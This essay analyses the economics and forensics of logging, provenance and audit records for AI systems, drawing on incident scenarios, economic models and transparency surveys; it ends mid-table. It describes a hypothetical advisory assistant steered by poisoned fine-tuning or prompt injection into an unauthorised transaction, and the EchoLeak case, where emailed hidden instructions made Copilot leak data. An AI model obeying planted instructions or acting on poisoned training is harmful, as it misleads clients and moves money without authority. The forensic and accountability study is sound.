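# Developer incentives for logging, provenance and audit infrastructure in AI systems

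## What AI records are and what an investigator needs from them

Record-keeping for AI systems means storing information about what a system received, did and produced, and where its parts came from, in a form that outsiders can later check. These records are mainly useful after a failure. If an AI system gives ruinous advice or moves money it should not have moved, a court, a regulator or the company itself has to reconstruct what happened from whatever records exist. The companies that built and ran the system decided what to record long before anyone knew there would be a dispute. Judging whether they have an incentive to keep fewer or poorer records than society would want requires some knowledge of what the records are, who holds them and what each can be used to prove.

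A log is a time-stamped record of what a system received, did and produced. In *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*, Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) count prompts, answers, tool calls, tool responses and metadata such as times and error codes as part of the log. Provenance is the documented origin and history of training data, a model or a piece of generated content. Audit infrastructure means the systems that store records, protect them from alteration and let authorised people search them. Forensic tooling is the software and methods for reconstructing an incident from records. It can be as simple as a keyword search, but when Dubois and colleagues searched transcripts for phrases that signal a refusal, they missed some clear refusals because the models had worded them differently.

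Usually one company, the developer, builds an AI system (the EU AI Act calls it the "provider"), and another, the deployer, uses it in its own work or service. Either may be able to watch the system without keeping any record. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) points out that the operator of an AI agent, a system that acts through tools such as browsers or payment services, can see everything that goes in and out. The company that provides one of those tools sees only the requests that reach its own service. But the operator may choose to store nothing, and software can scan the traffic for abuse without saving it.

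### One incident, three investigators

*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) works through a hypothetical incident at a regulated financial advisory firm. The firm deploys an assistant that runs on another company's language model. The assistant has a system prompt (standing instructions that precede every conversation), a retrieval store (documents from which the software pulls passages into the model's input), each customer's history, and a tool that executes transactions after policy checks. Over several weeks, the assistant begins steering clients toward a fraudulent product, and it eventually triggers a transaction that nobody authorised.

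When an AI assistant gives a client bad advice, five possible causes look the same to the client. Someone may have poisoned the data for fine-tuning, the extra round of training that adapts a model to a job. An entry in the retrieval store may be corrupt. An attacker may have used prompt injection, which means planting instructions in text that the assistant reads as data. The developer may have updated the model. The layer that authorises transactions may be weak.

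Dehghantanha and Homayoun classify investigators by what they can access, which determines what they can find out. The developer has white-box access, which covers the model's weights (the numbers that training produces and that determine its behaviour), the training data and the training process. The advisory firm, like most businesses that rent a model, has grey-box access, which covers what surrounds the model, such as logs, prompts, the retrieval store and the traces of tool calls. A regulator who arrives afterwards has black-box access, which covers inputs, outputs, timing and whatever the other two agree to hand over. In practice, an investigator may have only part of what a category covers, such as the weights without the training data, or the logs without the system prompt.

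In the story, the developer uses training-data attribution, which estimates which training examples pushed a model toward a given output, and links the steering to poisoned fine-tuning examples. Dehghantanha and Homayoun grade this finding as high confidence. The firm compares its prompts, retrieval entries, tool traces and policy logs. It establishes with medium confidence that the suspect retrieval entry does not reproduce the behaviour on its own and that the policy checks ran as configured. The regulator's confidence is low. It builds a surrogate, a model that imitates the original, and shows that the harmful behaviour was systematic, but it cannot tell whether the fault lay in the model or in the inputs, and by then the developer has updated the model.

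These grades come from a thought experiment, and no one has yet tried the procedure on a body of real investigations. "High" is also a little generous, since Dehghantanha and Homayoun themselves warn that attribution in large models is often approximate and hard for others to reproduce. Policy checks can also run exactly as configured when the configuration is bad, so the firm has narrowed the authorisation theory but has not ruled it out. The ranking still seems right, with the awkward consequence that only the party whose product is under suspicion can identify the cause.

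### What disappears first

Investigators of ordinary computers follow an order of volatility, a rule that they should first collect whatever will vanish first, so memory comes before disks and disks before archives. Dehghantanha and Homayoun propose a version for AI systems, from the most fleeting layer to the most stable:

1. Accelerator memory: the intermediate results of the model's calculation, held on the AI chip. The system may overwrite them before it has finished a single request. Recovering them usually takes instruments that somebody installed beforehand.
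2. The assembled context window: the complete text that the model received for one response, including the system prompt and retrieved passages. Unless the serving software saves it, it usually goes when the request ends.
3. Network and tool traffic in transit. An investigator can recover this only if capture was already running.
4. Host memory: the working state of the agent software on the server. Conventional methods can copy it, but tools for interpreting the copy are poor.
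5. Serving and inference logs. These are usually easy to collect if they exist, and whether they exist depends on whether someone switched logging on. Legal duties to log act on this layer.
6. The retrieval store. It survives but keeps changing as staff add and remove documents, so a copy reflects the day of copying and perhaps not the day of the harm.
7. Agent traces and agent memory, which persist where the agent software records them. Much of it now does.
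8. Weights and checkpoints (saved versions of the model). They are stable, and easy to copy for whoever holds them.
9. Training data and lineage. This is the most stable layer and often the most telling about poisoning, and it usually stays with the developer.

Logging copies the context window and the tool traffic into durable storage. For the advisory firm, losing the context window would probably do the most harm. If an attacker's instruction arrived in a document that someone later deleted, the saved context may contain the only remaining copy.

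The list also contains a mismatch, which Dehghantanha and Homayoun call the volatility-reachability inversion. Short-lived evidence exists only if somebody prepared for it. The durable evidence can best explain the cause, but the developer holds it and the party that first noticed the harm cannot get to it.

Real software fits this picture only in part. In *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, Gruber and Hilgert (2026) analyzed OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that people run on their own machines, by comparing copies of the disk before and after each action. Its session transcripts hold the conversation and the tool calls, and when a user deletes a session, the program only renames the file. But a hard-coded rule deletes the debug logs after 24 hours. On that schedule, an advice assistant would have had about one day of debug logs left from several weeks of steering.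 OpenClaw also does not store the context window as the model received it. It can keep a report of which files went into the prompt, but Gruber and Hilgert found that this report could be missing or cover only the latest state.

### Which record would settle which cause

A surviving record is useful to the extent that it lets an investigator tell one explanation from another. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) adapts methods that aviation and other safety-critical fields use to analyze human error, and sorts the causes of incidents into three kinds. System factors come from development and include training data, training methods, the system prompt, and the scaffolding (the code that connects a model to its tools). Contextual factors come from the particular use, such as a vague task, a broken tool or a malicious web page. Cognitive errors, a term that doesn't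 imply a humanlike mind, are visible failures in carrying out the task, such as overlooking an input, misreading it, making a bad choice or carrying out an action incorrectly.

To test these explanations, Ezell and colleagues want developers and deployers to keep three bodies of material:

- Activity logs, with the complete inputs and outputs of the model and of every other component, plus timestamps, version identifiers and anonymised user and session numbers.
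- System documentation on architecture, training and evaluations, with a change log for each version. In severe cases investigators should also get secure access to the same version in the same running environment.
- Tool information: what the agent tried to do with each tool, what came back, how it got access, what errors arose, and the tool's state before, during and after.

They propose that companies keep full logs for a default period, and for longer where incidents are more likely or could be worse, such as when an agent helps users make financial decisions.

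In their scheme, user prompts, outside information and tool records bear on contextual causes, while change logs and training documentation bear on system causes. The model's outputs and its reasoning trace (the working it writes out before it answers) bear on all three kinds. Applied to the five suspects in the advice incident, that gives roughly this:

| Suspected cause | Records to check | Would support it | Would count against it |
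|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned fine-tuning | Training data, change log | Fine-tuning examples that promote the product | The same steering in a version that predates those examples |
| Corrupt retrieval entry | Logged contexts, dated copies of the store | The entry appears in the affected conversations | Steering in conversations that never drew on the entry |
| Prompt injection | User prompts, outside text, reasoning trace | A planted instruction just before the advice changes | Complete inputs with no such instruction |
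| Model update | Change log, version identifiers | Steering starts with a new version | Steering starts well before any change |
| Weak authorisation | Tool calls, credentials, policy-check records | The check passed a request that no client had approved | A recorded approval that a sound check would also have accepted |

The last column is the hardest to satisfy. A single logged instruction is enough to make prompt injection a plausible explanation, but an investigator needs the complete inputs to rule it out, and a log that samples one conversation in ten cannot provide them.

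Reasoning traces probably deserve less weight than their place in the scheme suggests. Ezell and colleagues concede that a model's written reasoning does not always match what drives its answer. Gruber and Hilgert add that the developers of leading models such as Claude and Gemini return only summaries and an encrypted version of the reasoning, so a deployer's copy is incomplete from the start.

Public information about EchoLeak, a real flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, had the same kind of gap. An attacker could email hidden instructions that made the assistant reveal confidential data without the user doing anything. Researchers reported the flaw and Microsoft fixed it. From the public advisories, Ezell and colleagues could establish that Copilot's filters had let the instructions through, but not whether the model had failed to distinguish them from the user's own or had identified them as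 malicious and complied anyway. These failures would presumably need different fixes. An investigator would need the email, the intermediate prompts, the reasoning trace and the change log for the defences to tell which one occurred.

### Debugging logs and evidence

Engineers use logs to find faults and keep a service running, and a partial log deleted after a day may be enough for that. Evidence, however, has to withstand challenges from people who want to discredit it. Dehghantanha and Homayoun therefore ask for integrity, reproducibility and documented custody, meaning a record of who handled the material and how. In the incident they describe, the firm exports its traces with timestamps and hashes, which are short digital fingerprints that no longer match if anyone edits the file. Chaining the hashes together makes the whole log tamper-evident, so a reader can detect later changes or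 deletions.

*The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), a proposed design for agent software, states, "Audit is not identical to logs." In that design, an audit record carries rules about how long to keep it, who may read it, how to protect it and who is responsible for it. Without such rules, according to *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026), a security team finds unstructured, incomplete logs scattered across separate systems, with no guarantee that nobody has altered them. Both papers are design proposals, and neither measures how common such logs are.

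Even a complete, unaltered log may not be enough to answer a legal question. According to Janssen (2026), in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, a record is sufficient only if some procedure can derive the true answer from it in every case within scope. No such procedure exists if a lawful history and an unlawful one would leave the same record.

A bare log of the unauthorised transaction contains the payment, the time and the fact that the software permitted it. Those entries would be the same whether the assistant still had authority to trade for that client or the client had revoked it an hour earlier. According to Janssen, the record also needs a type that maps the event to a legal category, and the relation that determines the legal answer. Here, whether the payment was authorised depends on when someone granted the authority, what it covered and whether anyone had withdrawn it.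 Whether a human could have stopped the payment similarly depends on who had the power to override it and how much time they had.

The logic is hard to fault. How often real logs lack the additions is an empirical question, and Janssen has designed an experiment with expert panels but has not yet reported results. A record can pass the test and still be false or selectively kept.

In *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings*, Yun, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured one small version of the problem, using 64 cases from saved runs of agents at a simulated bank. Before calling a tool, each agent had to list the inputs it was relying on, using labels such as "in-3". Two language models, acting as investigators, then had to identify where a value had appeared earlier and which of those records the agent had cited. In one case, an agent read a bill and sent money to the account on it, citing in-3.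 Anyone reading the log can guess that in-3 is the bill, but they need a lookup table from labels to records to confirm it.

When the researchers withheld that table, one of the two readers, Anthropic's Sonnet, made unsupported claims about the cited source in 26 of the 28 cases where the answer depended on the table. It happened to be right in 22 of them, but an investigator asked under cross-examination how they knew would have no good answer. Supplying the table improved the supported findings of both readers. The study is narrow, covering only exact text matches and one simulated bank, but the missing item was just a short lookup table that someone had to save at the time.

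### Why nobody can make the record afterwards

Asking the same model the same question again is an unreliable substitute for a missing record, even when the operator turns the randomness off. A setting called temperature controls how freely a model chooses among likely next words, and at zero it always picks the most likely one. Hosted models still give varying answers to the same prompt at that setting, as Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains. The main reason is that servers process requests in batches of varying size. Batch size affects the order in which the chip adds numbers, and because computers round as they add, the order affects the last digits of the result. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports significant differences in output when the batch size, or the number or version of the chips,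 changes. Models that reason at length are affected most, since a rounding difference in the first few words can change the rest of the chain of thought.

Engineers can make a model's outputs repeatable. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that Thinking Machines Lab got identical outputs from 1,000 runs of one model, though throughput fell by about 61.5% in the baseline implementation. Another project reduces throughput less by enforcing exact repetition only for the traffic that needs it.

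An exact rerun still needs exact inputs. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) presents a forensic tool that replays an agent's failed run so that an investigator can change one step and see what follows. The tool needs a recording of every input that could have varied, including the model's own output. Without such a recording, small differences between runs grow. Gruber and Hilgert fixed every variable they could control and asked the assistant OpenClaw for a reminder. It either created a scheduled job or edited a text file of periodic tasks, depending on the context the model received. The two actions left different traces on the disk.

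The model may be gone as well. Developers can update a hosted model without telling anyone, and they retire old ones. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 on January 5, 2026 (*An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*), though it has committed to preserving model weights. Preserved weights cover only one of the nine layers, and they help only investigators who can get access to them. Dehghantanha and Homayoun want developers to supply what they call model-version attestation, a verifiable, time-stamped link between a behaviour and the exact model version, configuration, retrieval state and serving conditions that produced it. The regulator in their incident had no such attestation, only transcripts, a version number it had to take on trust, and a model that had already changed.

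## Why a developer may keep less than society would want

Somebody has to pay for a record before anyone knows whether an investigator will need it. A developer deciding whether to store complete contexts or a detailed change log will weigh its own costs and benefits, but it has little reason to count the gains and losses to victims, users and other companies. A small model helps show how much this matters and what might change the developer's decision.

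### The developer's choice and society's

Suppose a developer is deciding whether to keep full records for one product, meaning complete, tamper-evident logs stored for several years. The numbers below are hypothetical, chosen to keep the arithmetic easy.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value (millions of dollars, except p) |
|---|---|---|
| b | Everyday benefit to the developer, such as faster debugging | 2 a year |
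| p | Chance of a serious incident in a given year | 0.1 |
| d | Savings in diagnosis and legal defence | 10 per incident |
| e | Exposure, the extra legal liability that the developer expects because the record exists | 15 per incident |
| c | Cost of making, storing and securing the records | 4 a year |
| s | Value of the records to outsiders | 60 per incident |
| q | Privacy cost to the people whose data the records contain | 1 a year |

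The developer keeps the records if

b + p(d − e) > c

The left side is 2 + 0.1 × (10 − 15), or 1.5. The cost is 4, so the developer does not keep them.

Society as a whole gains from the records if

b + p(d + s) > c + q

Here the left side is 2 + 0.1 × (10 + 60) = 9 and the right side is 5, so the records are worth keeping, but the developer discards them.

Exposure is missing from society's version because damages are a transfer. If a log leads a court to award a victim 15 million dollars, the developer loses 15 million and the victim gains it, so the total is unchanged. Damages still matter, since they compensate people and give companies a reason to be careful, but any accidents they prevent should be counted in s. Lawyers' fees are a real cost to society, so they do not cancel out. If 3 million of the 15 million dollars were spent arguing over the logs, society's left side would fall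 from 9 to 8.7.

Keeping the records would leave the developer 2.5 worse off and society 4 better off, a gap of 6.5. The records' value to outsiders adds 6 to that gap and the developer's legal exposure adds 1.5, while the harm to privacy subtracts 1. With these numbers, fear of lawsuits is the smaller part of the problem. A law that abolished exposure would raise the developer's benefit only to 3, which is still less than the records' cost of 4. If they cost 2.5 a year instead, abolishing exposure would be enough to make the developer keep them.

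A penalty for lacking the record after a serious incident would change the developer's choice only if it exceeded 25 million dollars. Keeping the record avoids a one-in-ten chance of paying the penalty, so a tenth of the penalty plus the 1.5 million the record is already worth to the developer must exceed its cost of 4 million. In symbols, the penalty must exceed (c − b)/p + e − d, where the everyday shortfall, c − b, divided by p is 20 million and the net exposure, e − d, is 5 million. Because the shortfall is divided by p, the required penalty grows quickly as incidents become rarer, reaching 205 million at a one-in-a-hundred chance. If the authorities noticed only half of all missing records, the original 25 million would become 50 million, and a start-up with 10 million in assets could not pay either sum. An inspector who checked every year, whether or not an incident had occurred, would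 need to threaten a fine of only a little over 2.5 million.

The mismatch is worse for riskier products. If the chance of an incident rises from 0.1 to 0.4, the expected benefit of keeping records rises from 9 to 30 for society but falls from 1.5 to zero for the developer. As long as exposure is larger than the savings in diagnosis and defence, a developer has less reason to keep records of a system that is more likely to cause an incident.

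### Lessons that other people use

Most of the outside value in the model is an ordinary externality, meaning an effect on people outside the decision. In the advice incident, a saved context might show that an attacker had hidden an instruction in a retrieved document. Every company with a retrieval store could then check its own documents. The developer would have paid for the record and received the bad publicity, while its rivals would get the lesson for free. Victims would also gain, because they could prove what happened to them, and so would regulators, who could avoid writing a rule for the wrong cause.

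*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI companies have commercial reasons not to study their deployed systems closely, since bad findings could hurt sales or attract regulation. Companies hold the user logs, incident reports and fine-tuning data, which outside researchers mostly lack. The review covered 1,178 papers on AI safety and reliability that five large AI companies and six US universities published between January 2020 and March 2025. Only 4% of the companies' papers covered high-stakes deployment issues, such as persuasion, medical and financial uses, or legal liabilities like hallucination and copyright.

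That figure is weak evidence about incentives. The share among university papers was 6%, and professors have no product to protect. They may avoid the subject because they lack the data, as Strauss and colleagues would presumably reply, or because it was unfashionable. A count of published papers also leaves out research that companies keep to themselves. The paper's more useful point here is that opening logs and training data to researchers may expose a company to liability. Strauss and colleagues think researchers will probably need safe harbours, which are legal protections for companies that share such material. A safe harbour would reduce e but would not pay the developer for any of s.

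### Quality that buyers cannot see

A developer could capture some of the outside value if customers paid extra for good records. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2005), a survey of the economics of accident law, explains when buyers reward a firm for being careful. Buyers compare products by their full price, which is the market price plus the accident losses they expect to bear themselves. If buyers can observe how risky each firm's product is, a firm that spends money on care can charge for it, and the market produces the right amount of care even without liability. If buyers know only the average risk across all firms, a careful firm cannot charge more than a careless one, so without liability no firm spends anything on care.

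This is related to the "lemons" problem, which the economist George Akerlof described in 1970 using the market for used cars. Sellers know which cars are bad and buyers don't, so buyers will pay only an average price, and owners of good cars have less reason to sell.

Record quality seems much closer to the case where buyers know only the average. A customer can see that a product has a log viewer, but will find it much harder to tell whether the logs omit nine conversations in ten, whether anyone could alter them, or whether they will still exist in three years. The customer usually finds out when something has gone wrong, long after signing the contract.

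An auditor could check on the customer's behalf, but then somebody has to judge the auditor. *Both eyes open* (Bova, 2024) models this problem with evolutionary game theory, in which players gradually copy whatever strategies earn the most. In the model, good auditors pay for better tools and detect unsafe behaviour, while poor auditors save the money and detect nothing. If the government cannot tell them apart and pays each the same fee, poor auditing remains more profitable. Bounties for catching violations can also fail, because companies behave well when they face a good auditor, who then finds few violations and earns little. Bova proposes paying auditors unless evidence emerges that they missed something they should have found. For an AI system, that evidence would often have to come from the audited company's own logs, which the company may not have kept.

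### Release races and divided responsibility

The same model covers competition to release a product. A company that skips safety work usually reaches the market before a careful rival. Without effective auditing, a careful company facing such a rival gets none of the long-term prize and still pays for its precautions. Over a middle range of risk, which Bova calls the dilemma zone, the companies would be better off as a group if they were all careful, but competition leads them to be careless.

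This theory is about precautions in general and probably applies unevenly to records. Switching on storage for prompts and tool calls should not delay a release by much. But tracing where training data came from, or linking every output to an exact model version and configuration, takes engineers away from the product while a rival is catching up. In the model, a race raises c most for the provenance and version records that could identify the cause of an incident.

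Responsibility for records is also divided among companies. In a version of the model where the everyday benefit is 5 a year, a single company doing everything would gain 4.5 against a cost of 4 and would keep the records. Suppose instead that a developer and a deployer split the work. If the deployer gets 3 of the 5 in everyday benefit and the developer pays 3 of the 4 in costs, the developer spends 3 to get 2, even before counting incidents. It will not keep the records unless the deployer pays it to. The deployer could write the payment and a record-keeping duty into the contract, but like other buyers, it would have trouble checking what it had bought.

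An incident also gives the developer and the deployer opposing interests. A log proving that the deployer's authorisation checks failed exposes the deployer to liability and helps the developer defend itself. Each company therefore has a reason to keep records of the other's mistakes, and the two sets of records may still be incomplete when combined.

Strauss and colleagues write that a model rented through an API (a connection that lets one company's software call another's) may lack many of the safeguards in the developer's own app. Responsibility for safety then passes to the company that builds on the model, and they found little or no published research on how well such companies carry it out. Their example on the developer's side is Clio, a tool Anthropic uses to study conversations while protecting privacy. At the time they wrote, it covered users of Anthropic's app but not businesses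 using the API.

### Does liability discourage learning about risk?

A common worry is that companies will avoid learning about dangers they could be held liable for, so holding developers liable could leave everyone less informed. Economists have studied this for decades and find that the effect depends on the kind of liability a company faces.

Under strict liability, an injurer pays for any harm it causes, however careful it was. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it took less care than the court's standard required. The standard paper on how these rules affect the incentive to learn about risk is Shavell's *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (1992). *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information About Risk* (Bajtelsmit and Thistle, 2014) summarises Shavell as showing that strict liability leads injurers to learn exactly as much about risk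 as society would want. Under negligence, the result depends on the details of the rule.

An example shows why. Suppose a company does not know whether its product is dangerous, in which case an accident costs 100, or fairly safe, in which case an accident costs 10. The two are equally likely. The chance of an accident is 10%, and spending 3 on precautions cuts it to 5%. (These numbers are also invented, and also in millions of dollars.)

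A company that knows its product is dangerous should spend the 3, for a total expected cost of 8 instead of 10. If it knows that the product is safe, it should spend nothing and expect losses of 1. The average is 4.5. A company that doesn't know has to plan for an average accident of 55. Precautions would bring its total to 5.75 and doing nothing would cost 5.5, so it does nothing. Learning the truth therefore saves society 1. What it saves the company depends on the law:

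| Rule | Company's expected cost if ignorant | Average cost if informed | Company's gain from learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | 5.5 | 4.5 | 1 |
| Negligence, where failing to learn is itself negligent | 5.5 | 1.5 | 4 |
| Negligence, judged by what the company actually knew | 0 | 1.5 | −1.5 |

Under strict liability the company bears all the harm, so its gain from finding out whether the product is dangerous equals society's. If the law treats ignorance as negligence, an informed company that takes proper care escapes liability, so its gain is larger than society's and it may spend too much on finding out. But if a court asks only whether the company acted reasonably on what it knew, a company that doesn't know of the danger can do nothing about it without being liable. Learning of the danger would oblige it to spend 3. This strategic ignorance is what people usually fear when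 they say that logs create liability, since a log of a hundred near misses makes it hard to argue later that nobody knew.

Bajtelsmit and Thistle add that insurance can make ignorance attractive even under strict liability. An ignorant company can buy full cover for a certain cost of 5.5. If the company and its insurer learn the truth, it will pay either 8 or 1. The average is lower, at 4.5, but a company that dislikes risk might still prefer the certain 5.5. An insurer can remove this problem by charging everyone 4.5 and refunding 3 to any company that discovers a danger and takes the precautions. Every informed company then pays 4.5 in total, including the cost of any precautions. Large AI developers can presumably tolerate more risk than this theory assumes, so the insurance effect is more likely to matter for small ones.

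*Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* concerns a separate danger that arises when the law forces a company to reveal what it learns. In Polinsky and Shavell's (2010) model, firms can pay to discover how harmful their products are. If disclosure is voluntary, a firm publishes good news and hides bad news. Customers are suspicious when a firm is silent, but they cannot tell whether it is hiding something or never looked.

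Suppose, for example, that a firm earns 14 after good news and 7 after bad news, with equal odds. Under a duty to disclose, a firm that never investigated earns 10, because its customers know it isn't hiding anything. Investigating would bring an average of 10.5, a gain of only 0.5. Without the duty, any silent firm earns 9. A firm that investigates then earns 14 if the news is good, or stays silent and earns 9 if it is bad, for an average of 11.5 and a gain of 2.5. If investigating costs 1, the firm does it only when it can withhold bad news.

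Polinsky and Shavell find that either voluntary or mandatory disclosure can be better for society, because people hear more good news under voluntary disclosure and more bad news, from firms that have any, under mandatory disclosure. This is true whether firms face no liability or are liable for negligence. It is not true under strict liability, because customers who know they will be fully compensated don't care how risky the product is. US courts judge claims about unsafe design and missing warnings by a standard close to negligence, so the strict liability that would remove the problem often doesn't apply.

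Forced disclosure discourages firms from investigating their products, but this drawback would vanish if the state could also require them to investigate. Regulators already do this in a limited way. US rules, for example, require bicycle makers to test brakes for a rider of 150 pounds, but not for a heavier one. A duty to keep logs is the same kind of requirement, and it makes a duty to hand them over less likely to backfire.

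These theories fit AI records imperfectly. A log is partly a by-product of running a service, while the firms in the models buy information on purpose. More seriously, Bajtelsmit and Thistle assume that courts work perfectly. In their model, everybody can verify after an accident how careful the injurer was, and the size of the loss reveals whether the activity was dangerous. For an AI system, that verification depends on the records. If the victim cannot show that the system caused the loss, the developer may pay nothing even under strict liability, and the argument that strict liability gives companies a reason to learn about their risks no longer holds.

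According to Shavell's survey, courts traditionally hold a defendant liable only if the chance that it caused the harm is above 50%. The advice incident had five suspected causes. If two of them would be the developer's responsibility, and no record makes any of the five more likely than the others, the chance that the developer was responsible is 40% and it pays nothing. Real courts do not calculate the odds this mechanically, but the developer would still serve its own interests better by not keeping a record that settled the cause. Some courts have instead made defendants pay in proportion to the probability that they were responsible. The developer would then owe 40% of the loss, so it would benefit from a record that cleared it.

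### When records pay for themselves

Many engineers would find this account too pessimistic. Companies keep logs because they cannot run a service without them, and Strauss and colleagues themselves call monitoring essential to quality assurance for deployed models. Standard tools have made logging easier. In the model, the developer keeps full records without any legal duty once the everyday benefit exceeds 4.5 a year or the cost falls below 1.5. A service that uses its logs for billing, catching abuse and improving the next version could easily exceed that benefit threshold.

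Lawsuits can also encourage record-keeping. Courts make mistakes about how careful a defendant was, and Shavell's survey shows that this tends to make people more careful than the law requires, to leave a margin for error. Creating proof of care is another way to guard against such mistakes. A doctor may order an electrocardiogram partly because it leaves a record in the file, which listening to the patient's heart does not. For a developer that has good policy checks and follows them, a log may be the cheapest way to prove it. In the model, such a developer's savings (d) are higher than its exposure (e), but with b at 2 and c at 4, they must be higher by 20 to cover the everyday shortfall.

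This does not solve the problem by itself, because a missing record does not reliably show that a developer was careless. It would if careful developers all kept records and everyone knew that good records were cheap and normal. But a developer with no log can say that storage was expensive or that it wanted to protect its users, and often this will be true. A missing log is therefore ambiguous for the same reason that silence is in Polinsky and Shavell's model.

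A developer can even keep more records than society would want if their everyday benefit is high. Suppose that benefit is 5, the value to outsiders is only 10 and the privacy cost is 5, perhaps because the product is a companion chatbot that people confide in. The developer keeps everything because it gains 4.5 at a cost of 4. Society would prefer that the developer not keep the records, since the total gain is 7 and the total cost is 9.

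The case for optimism is strongest for recent logs, because a developer can keep some logs and delete others. Suppose that records less than a month old provide 1.9 of the original 2 in everyday benefit, and that keeping a month's worth costs 0.5. The developer will pay for that month. Storing the rest would cost another 3.5 and add only 0.1 in benefit, so the developer deletes each log after 30 days. If an assistant had been steering clients for six weeks before anyone noticed, the conversations in which the steering began would already be gone.

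## What developers record and disclose today

If developers keep logs mainly for everyday use, they should have plenty of recent logs and far fewer complete, protected records that last for years. Surveys of AI companies rarely settle whether this is so, because they tend to merge five questions:

1. Does anyone make the record?
2. Is it complete enough to rule explanations out?
3. How long does the company keep it?
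4. Could someone alter it without leaving a trace?
5. Can outsiders see it?

Public evidence shows fairly clearly that developers make many records and that outsiders can see few of them. Evidence on whether the records are complete is patchy, and there is almost none on how long developers keep them or whether anyone alters them. That is unfortunate, because the shortfall is probably worst on those last two points.

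### What 30 AI agents show their users

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents 30 widely used agents, including ChatGPT Agent, Claude Code and Microsoft Copilot Studio. It has 45 fields for each agent, covering matters such as the legal entity behind it, its tools, monitoring and emergency stops. The researchers used public information available at the end of 2025 and looked at interfaces through demos and accounts where they could, but they did not test how any agent behaved. The companies had four weeks to correct their entries, and only four of the 30 entries drew substantive comments.

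Ten of the agents show users their reasoning and detailed traces of their actions. Six show summarised reasoning without detailed records of tool use. Twelve offer no usage monitoring, or only notify users who reach a usage limit. For many agents sold to businesses, Staufer and colleagues could not tell from public information whether a customer can monitor individual runs.

These counts cover only what the user sees, so the twelve agents may still have logs. A company that enforces a rate limit must be counting requests, and it may be storing every one of them in full. "None found" in the Index means only that the researchers found no public information. They wrote "None" where they had confirmed that something was absent. A trace on the screen may disappear when the user closes the window, so it isn't necessarily a lasting record.

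The counts are better evidence of who depends on whom for records. A customer using one of the twelve would have to ask the developer what the agent did, unless the customer had set up its own logging. Websites that agents visit can be worse off. Seven of the 30 agents have published identifiers and network addresses that let websites recognise them. Six use identifiers that resemble an ordinary Chrome browser's, so a shop that logs an order from one of them may be unable to tell whether a person or a program placed it. Only ChatGPT Agent signs its requests cryptographically, which gives a website proof of their origin that it can check and keep without asking OpenAI for its logs.

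### Why the transparency score fell

The other large survey, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), covers companies instead of products. It scored 13 developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other products run, on 100 indicators worth one point each. Of these, 34 concern the resources that went into the model, 30 concern the model itself and 36 concern its use after release.

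The team contacted 23 companies. Seven wrote reports on themselves, and the team compiled reports on six others from public sources, with help from an AI agent. Two people scored each of the 1,300 answers separately and agreed on 89.4% of them. The companies could then dispute their scores or supply more information, which raised the average score by nearly ten points.

The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index fell from 58 in 2024 to 40.69 in 2025, but much of the drop comes from changes in the survey. Nine indicators stayed the same, 55 were new, and several of the others became stricter. Four of the companies were also new. Stanford CRFM's summary page for the project, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), lists their scores as 32 for DeepSeek, 26 for Alibaba, and 14 each for xAI and Midjourney.

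Without those four, the 2025 average would have been about 49. The published year-on-year changes imply that the same nine companies averaged about 55 in 2024, so their average fell by five or six points, not 17. The stricter questions explain an unknown part of that smaller drop, as does a change in who wrote the reports. All nine companies wrote their own in 2024, but Anthropic and Mistral did not in 2025. Reports compiled by the team score about half as much as companies' own reports, partly because a company can disclose new information when it writes one.

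The average also hides large changes in both directions. IBM rose from 64 to 95, while Mistral fell from 55 to 18. Some companies clearly disclosed less than before on the same subject. OpenAI named its computing provider in 2024 but not in 2025. In 2024, Amazon described how it numbers and announces new model versions, but a year later it said it does not publicly disclose versioning protocols for its Nova models. Investigators need this information to link a harmful output to a particular model. All 13 companies publish a change log, but at least six disclose no versioning protocol.

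Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all members of an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid a very low rank but "lack incentives to be highly transparent". This is an inference from five scores, and the wider results suggest that incentives don't determine everything. IBM earned all 34 points for disclosing the resources behind its model, while Mistral and Midjourney earned none. Wan and colleagues conclude that much of this variation depends on what each organisation chooses to do.

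Twelve of the 13 companies publish evaluations of their models' capabilities, but only four evaluated risks before release and reported the results when the model came out. Of the disclosure patterns, this one best fits a fear of liability. Wan and colleagues point out that good capability results help sell a model, while risk results could encourage lawsuits.

A transparency score is a poor measure of record-keeping. On some indicators, a company can earn the point by stating that it does not have the information and naming the company that does. IBM and Writer scored highest, and both say they lack data from deployers on how much their models are used and for what. A low score is also ambiguous. In 2024, OpenAI disclosed that it used human reviewers and automated classifiers to find misuse, warned or banned repeat offenders, and investigated anomalies in the traffic from companies using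 its API. The corresponding document for its o3 model contains far less about enforcement. OpenAI presumably kept looking for abuse, but outsiders cannot tell whether it recorded less or only published less.

### Records on the user's own computer

Researchers can examine records directly when the software runs on a computer they control. In *Forensic Implications of Localized AI*, Murtuza (2026) studied Ollama, LM Studio and llama.cpp, three programs that run language models on the user's own machine, so conversations need never reach the developer. Murtuza installed each program on clean Windows and Linux systems, ran the same ten prompts, shut the systems down and searched copies of the disks.

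| Program | Prompts found on disk | Replies found on disk |
|---|---|---|
| LM Studio | All ten | All ten |
| Ollama | All ten, when typed at the command line | None in the prompt history |
| llama.cpp | Those included in the command that started the program | None in the command history |

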